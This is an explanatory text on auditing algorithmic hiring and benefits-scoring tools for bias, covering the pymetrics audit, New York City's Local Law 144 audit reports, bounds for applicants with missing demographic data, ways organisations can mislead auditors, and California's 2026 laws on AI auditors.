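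Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university. According to Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the company paid in instalments, the last of them before it received the findings, so it could not make payment depend on a good result. The auditors published the contract and budget. They kept the right to report any problem after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix it, and they didn't tell the company which tests they planned. However, at the company's request, they removed the detailed account of how it trains its models from the public report.

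The two sides agreed beforehand that the audit would concern one claim, that every model pymetrics released had passed the four-fifths rule. The auditors turned this into five questions:

| Question | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly to two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups? | Yes |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | No, pymetrics used them only to test finished models |
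| Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying false data? | They tried and failed |
| Do safeguards exist against mistakes or misconduct by staff? | Yes, a checklist of over 100 questions and review by a second data scientist |
| Does the way pymetrics prepares data undermine the test? | Not substantially |

The fourth answer depends on people following the procedure. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from skipping the bias test and uploading a model. The auditors considered the checklist and second reviewer reasonable protection, because a deliberate breach would need two people to cooperate.

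The auditors examined how the code handles players who skip part of a game. It fills each gap with the median value for all players. Both the gaps and the typical results differed between groups, so the auditors filled the gaps in other ways and repeated the bias test. The model still passed, even when they accepted only the top 20% of players.

This check used one client's model. The auditors received eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was a blank template, six came from recent projects, and one came with its full data. pymetrics said it had picked five of the six at random. It picked the sixth because the client had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The auditors assumed the company was acting in good faith. They also watched an employee train, test and release a model, which gave them some evidence that the code they had read was the code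 in use.

The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the limits they listed. This is good evidence about the code, and no comparison of hiring outcomes could have provided it. For example, two groups can have equal selection rates even if a model uses race directly.

### How the audit fits with later findings

Bommasani and Bana later found adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 of the 772 pymetrics positions they could test. The 2020 auditors had checked how pymetrics tested a model before release, while Bommasani and Bana measured what happened to applicants, so the finding doesn't show that the audit was wrong.

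Before release, pymetrics tested each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players, with equal numbers from each racial and ethnic group and each sex. The applicants for a particular job may be quite different. Suppose a model passes 70% of players who take many risks in the games and 30% of cautious ones:

| | Black people who take many risks | White people who take many risks | Black pass rate | White pass rate | Impact ratio |
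|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 50% | 55% | 50% | 52% | 0.96 |
| Applicants for one job | 40% | 75% | 46% | 60% | 0.77 |

The code correctly tested the same model in both rows. The model passes in the first row and fails in the second because the job attracted a different mix of people.

Wilson and colleagues reported that they could not directly audit whether the reference group resembled future applicants. The group could include only people who had applied to earlier pymetrics clients and answered an optional survey. The company supplied some reassuring figures, such as the 191 countries that players came from, but the auditors noted that these did not guarantee enough variety for every job.

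pymetrics also said that it tested released models again on real applicants and replaced any that failed. This was the step most likely to catch the problem in the second row, and it was outside the audit's scope. The auditors therefore couldn't say how well it worked, and the later results don't show whether pymetrics noticed the gaps or what it did about them.

The later study covers four years of applications, but the auditors made no claims about models built before or after their visit. They also made no claims about models that pymetrics had customised for a client.

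The auditors also agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as a standard or test combinations of race and sex. pymetrics had been interested in such combinations, but feared legal trouble if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't recognise. Nor did the auditors examine whether the games predict job performance, which they considered beyond their expertise as computer scientists. An employer who read only that pymetrics had passed the audit could easily have assumed that someone had checked this.

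### Outcomes without the model: Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and the employer must publish a summary. The law doesn't require the auditor to examine the training data, the model or the quality of the people hired, and it sets no minimum impact ratio.

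For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year looking for these summaries, which the city does not collect in one place. By November 2024 they had 44 reports covering 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and position as one audit. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because employers have wide freedom to decide whether their tools fall under it.

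Slightly over half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier study of 13 reports that Gerchick and colleagues cite, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. One audit can report 20 or more ratios, and if each of 20 independent ratios had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would include at least one. When Gerchick and colleagues counted the breakdowns by sex, by race and by both separately, 23% of the breakdowns included a ratio below 0.8, and none of those were by sex alone.

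How informative the ratios are depends on the data behind them. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records, and Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. Some ratios didn't measure how a tool treats applicants at all. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another report's test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

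Real records can also be uninformative about a particular employer. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer could publish an audit with few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. They also found identical results in reports posted by different companies. Pooling can hide a gap in one position, as in the example of the warehouse and finance jobs, and readers of these reports can't check for one because the separate figures aren't public.

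For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor must report the share of each group that scores above the median. Few employers use the median as their cut-off. Suppose two groups each have 500 applicants, and the employer interviews the top 10%:

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 260 (52%) | 240 (48%) | 0.92 |
| In the top 10% | 70 (14%) | 30 (6%) | 0.43 |

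The published ratio would be 0.92, although applicants from group B are less than half as likely to get an interview.

The auditor may also leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In practice, this often excluded Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. A percentage is a poor way to identify groups too small to give reliable ratios. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the rule allows an auditor to omit a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough for a fairly precise estimate. The benefits agency's minority group makes up exactly 2% of its records, so an auditor could omit it under the same rule if one of the group's 400 records went missing.

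The rules also call for enough data for a "statistically significant" audit, but they don't define the phrase. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that it makes sense only if the auditor first decides what to presume. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair until the data show otherwise, an employer benefits from supplying less data. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 36 of 100 from another, a difference that is just significant (z = 2.0). With half as many applicants and the same rates, z falls to 1.4, and the auditor can no longer reject the presumption of fairness. If the auditor instead presumes that the tool is unfair, the employer has a reason to supply more data.

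When Gerchick and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no enforcement action by the city agency responsible for the audits. The law also doesn't require an employer to do anything about a bad result.

### Applicants whose group nobody recorded

In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants with missing information than without. The law requires auditors to report how many of these applicants they left out, but forbids them from guessing the missing information from other data.

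Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Suppose a group has a_app known applicants, of whom the tool selected a_sel, and the group of x further applicants is unknown. If all x belong to this group, its selection rate SR must satisfy

a_sel / (a_app + x) ≤ SR ≤ (a_sel + x) / (a_app + x)

The left side is the selection rate if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the right side is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

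Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the group selected most often has a selection rate of 50%. The reported impact ratio is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. But another 50 applicants did not state their group. If they all belong to this group and the tool rejected them, its rate is 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.60. If they all belong to it and the tool selected them, its rate is 95/150, or 63%, and the ratio is 1.27. This group would then be the most selected, and the group with the 50% rate would have a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

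On this calculation, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many people were missing. This is a worst case because it assumes that the missing applicants all belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing people were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the example, if the group makes up a fifth of known applicants, it would be assigned 10 of the 50 unknown ones, and the ratio would be between 0.82 and 1.00.

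An auditor can narrow the range without guessing anyone's race. The tool also processed the applicants whose group is unknown, so the employer knows how many of them it selected. Suppose it selected 24 and rejected 26. The group's selection rate is lowest, at 45/126, if all 26 rejected applicants and none of the selected ones belong to it. The rate is highest, at 69/124, if the reverse is true. If the most selected group is so large that a few more people would barely change its rate, the impact ratio must be between 0.71 and 1.11. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report selection rates for applicants whose group is unknown, which the law doesn't require.

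### When the auditor sees the wrong model or the wrong data

All these results depend on the organisation showing the auditor its real system. It could instead show the auditor a fairer model than the one it uses for everyone else. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

An auditor who can only submit cases and read the scores can't tell whether those scores come from the model used on real claimants. Suppose a benefits agency scores the auditor's cases with model A and its claimants with model B. An honest agency that used A for everyone would give the auditor exactly the same scores, so no analysis of them could distinguish the two agencies, however many cases the auditor submitted. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a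 system behaves in practice, but this holds only if the auditor's cases reach the system in use. The paper lists protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

The auditor needs evidence from decisions the agency has already made. One method is to choose past claims at random, submit them to the model again, and compare the new scores with those stored at the time. If the new and stored scores differ on 2% of claims, a random sample of 150 would include at least one difference about 95% of the time. If they differ on only 0.2%, the auditor needs about 1,500 claims for the same chance of finding one. The sample must come from a complete list, such as the payment records, and the agency must not be able to change old scores. The auditor should also allow for differences with a legitimate cause, such as a correction to a claimant's income.

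The digital signature that Galdon Clavell recommends doesn't show that the live system uses the signed file. To check this, the auditor could ask staff without warning to fetch the model from the live system, and watch them do it. The live demonstration at pymetrics was a weaker check because the employee knew that the auditors were watching.

Auditors sometimes pose as ordinary users so that the organisation can't recognise their test cases. This works well for job applications or online services, but to submit false benefit claims, auditors would need permission from someone senior, who would have to keep the test secret from the team that runs the model.

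An employer can mislead an auditor by selecting which data to supply, even if the model is real. Suppose an employer has 50 applicants a month from each of two groups, and its tool selects 50% of one and 37.5% of the other on average. The true impact ratio is 0.75, but the monthly ratio would be 0.8 or more by chance in about 40% of months. An employer that supplied only its best month out of 12 would almost certainly pass. Local Law 144 lets employers leave out some periods if they disclose the omission. Gerchick and colleagues mention the related danger of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model with the most favourable figures.

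To keep records from being left out, the auditor should set the period in advance and draw the records from the database without the organisation's help. The auditor should also check the total against an independent count. If an agency paid or refused 10,000 claims but supplied records for only 9,400, the auditor has to find out what happened to the other 600.

Published reports can disappear as well. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers or auditors often posted a new report at the previous year's web address, overwriting the old report. They recommend that employers file every audit with the responsible agency and that the agency keep them all public.

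### How much access is enough?

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Unlike training data or source code, this access provides evidence about the specific model that an organisation uses or plans to use. The auditor can try cases that haven't occurred yet and apply the same tests after developers change the model's design. The organisation doesn't have to reveal how the model works, and the tests need relatively little money or expertise.

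These are good reasons to guarantee black-box access, but the paper doesn't claim that such access is always sufficient. An auditor can't use it to determine what the developers intended or whether they worked carefully, and both can matter in a legal case. At the benefits agency, an auditor could submit the same claim with and without a letter to the employer and see that the letter raises the score. The auditor couldn't tell from the scores when investigators send the letter, or that one office's claims are missing from the data. Fixing either problem requires records and people who know the process.

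Sometimes an auditor doesn't need to submit cases. For example, an auditor can calculate the rates that Local Law 144 requires from records of past applicants alone, if those records are complete. An auditor who has to choose might therefore ask for real decisions and their outcomes before asking for the model's parameters.

Companies object to wider access mainly because of trade secrets and privacy. With enough access, an auditor could rebuild the system. The training procedure is arguably a company's most valuable secret, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Records of applicants or patients can expose personal details, and European regulators may handle such data only as far as necessary and proportionate. The law can also support secrecy. California's privacy act, for example, lets businesses leave trade secrets out of their risk assessments.

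The pymetrics audit shows that an auditor can often see a great deal without making it public. The auditors did all their work on a rented computer that the company had set up, so the code and data never left that computer. The data contained no names, and a confidentiality agreement covered the code, data and internal manuals but not the findings. Gerchick and colleagues mention another arrangement, in which auditors run any test they like on the full model through a remote connection, without seeing its parameters.

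Both arrangements have drawbacks. A company that owns the computer can see which tests the auditor runs, and one that controls the connection can choose which model answers the auditor's queries. Readers of the public report also have to trust the auditors about what was removed. These are reasons to have a regulator or university host the system and to let a second auditor see the unredacted report, but they don't justify refusing access altogether. The case for secrecy is especially weak for a public body such as the benefits agency, which has no competitors, although claimants' privacy still needs protection and staff may worry that publishing the formula would help people cheat.

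### California's laws on AI auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws about the people who carry out such audits. The first requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered" audit, one that examines the controls an organisation needs to comply with state law.

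Registered auditors must be independent. They may accept a reasonable fee but may not audit their own work. An individual may not negotiate for a job with the audited organisation during the audit, or work on the audit if they had a major role in its subject as an employee of the organisation in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their own profession's standards.

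The auditor's report must state the scope, list anything within it that the auditor did not assess, and describe any material gaps in the evidence or access. These rules would make it harder to hide missing records behind a reassuring result. But they don't prevent an organisation from agreeing a narrow scope, and the law requires the auditor to give the report to the organisation, not to the public.

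The second law concerns independent verification organisations, which the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) explains that a state agency must take steps to select and regulate them by January 2028, and must consult working groups about standards. Under an early draft, courts would have presumed that developers had taken reasonable care if such an organisation had certified their system, but the official summary of the final law does not mention this provision. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

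Neither law requires anyone to have a system audited. While the second bill was still under discussion, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the state did not yet require independent AI audits. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told CIO Dive that she expects the laws to be a first step towards more required audits. If she is right, California will have rules for auditors before it has decided which systems they must examine. New York City, by contrast, required audits without specifying what access the auditors should have.
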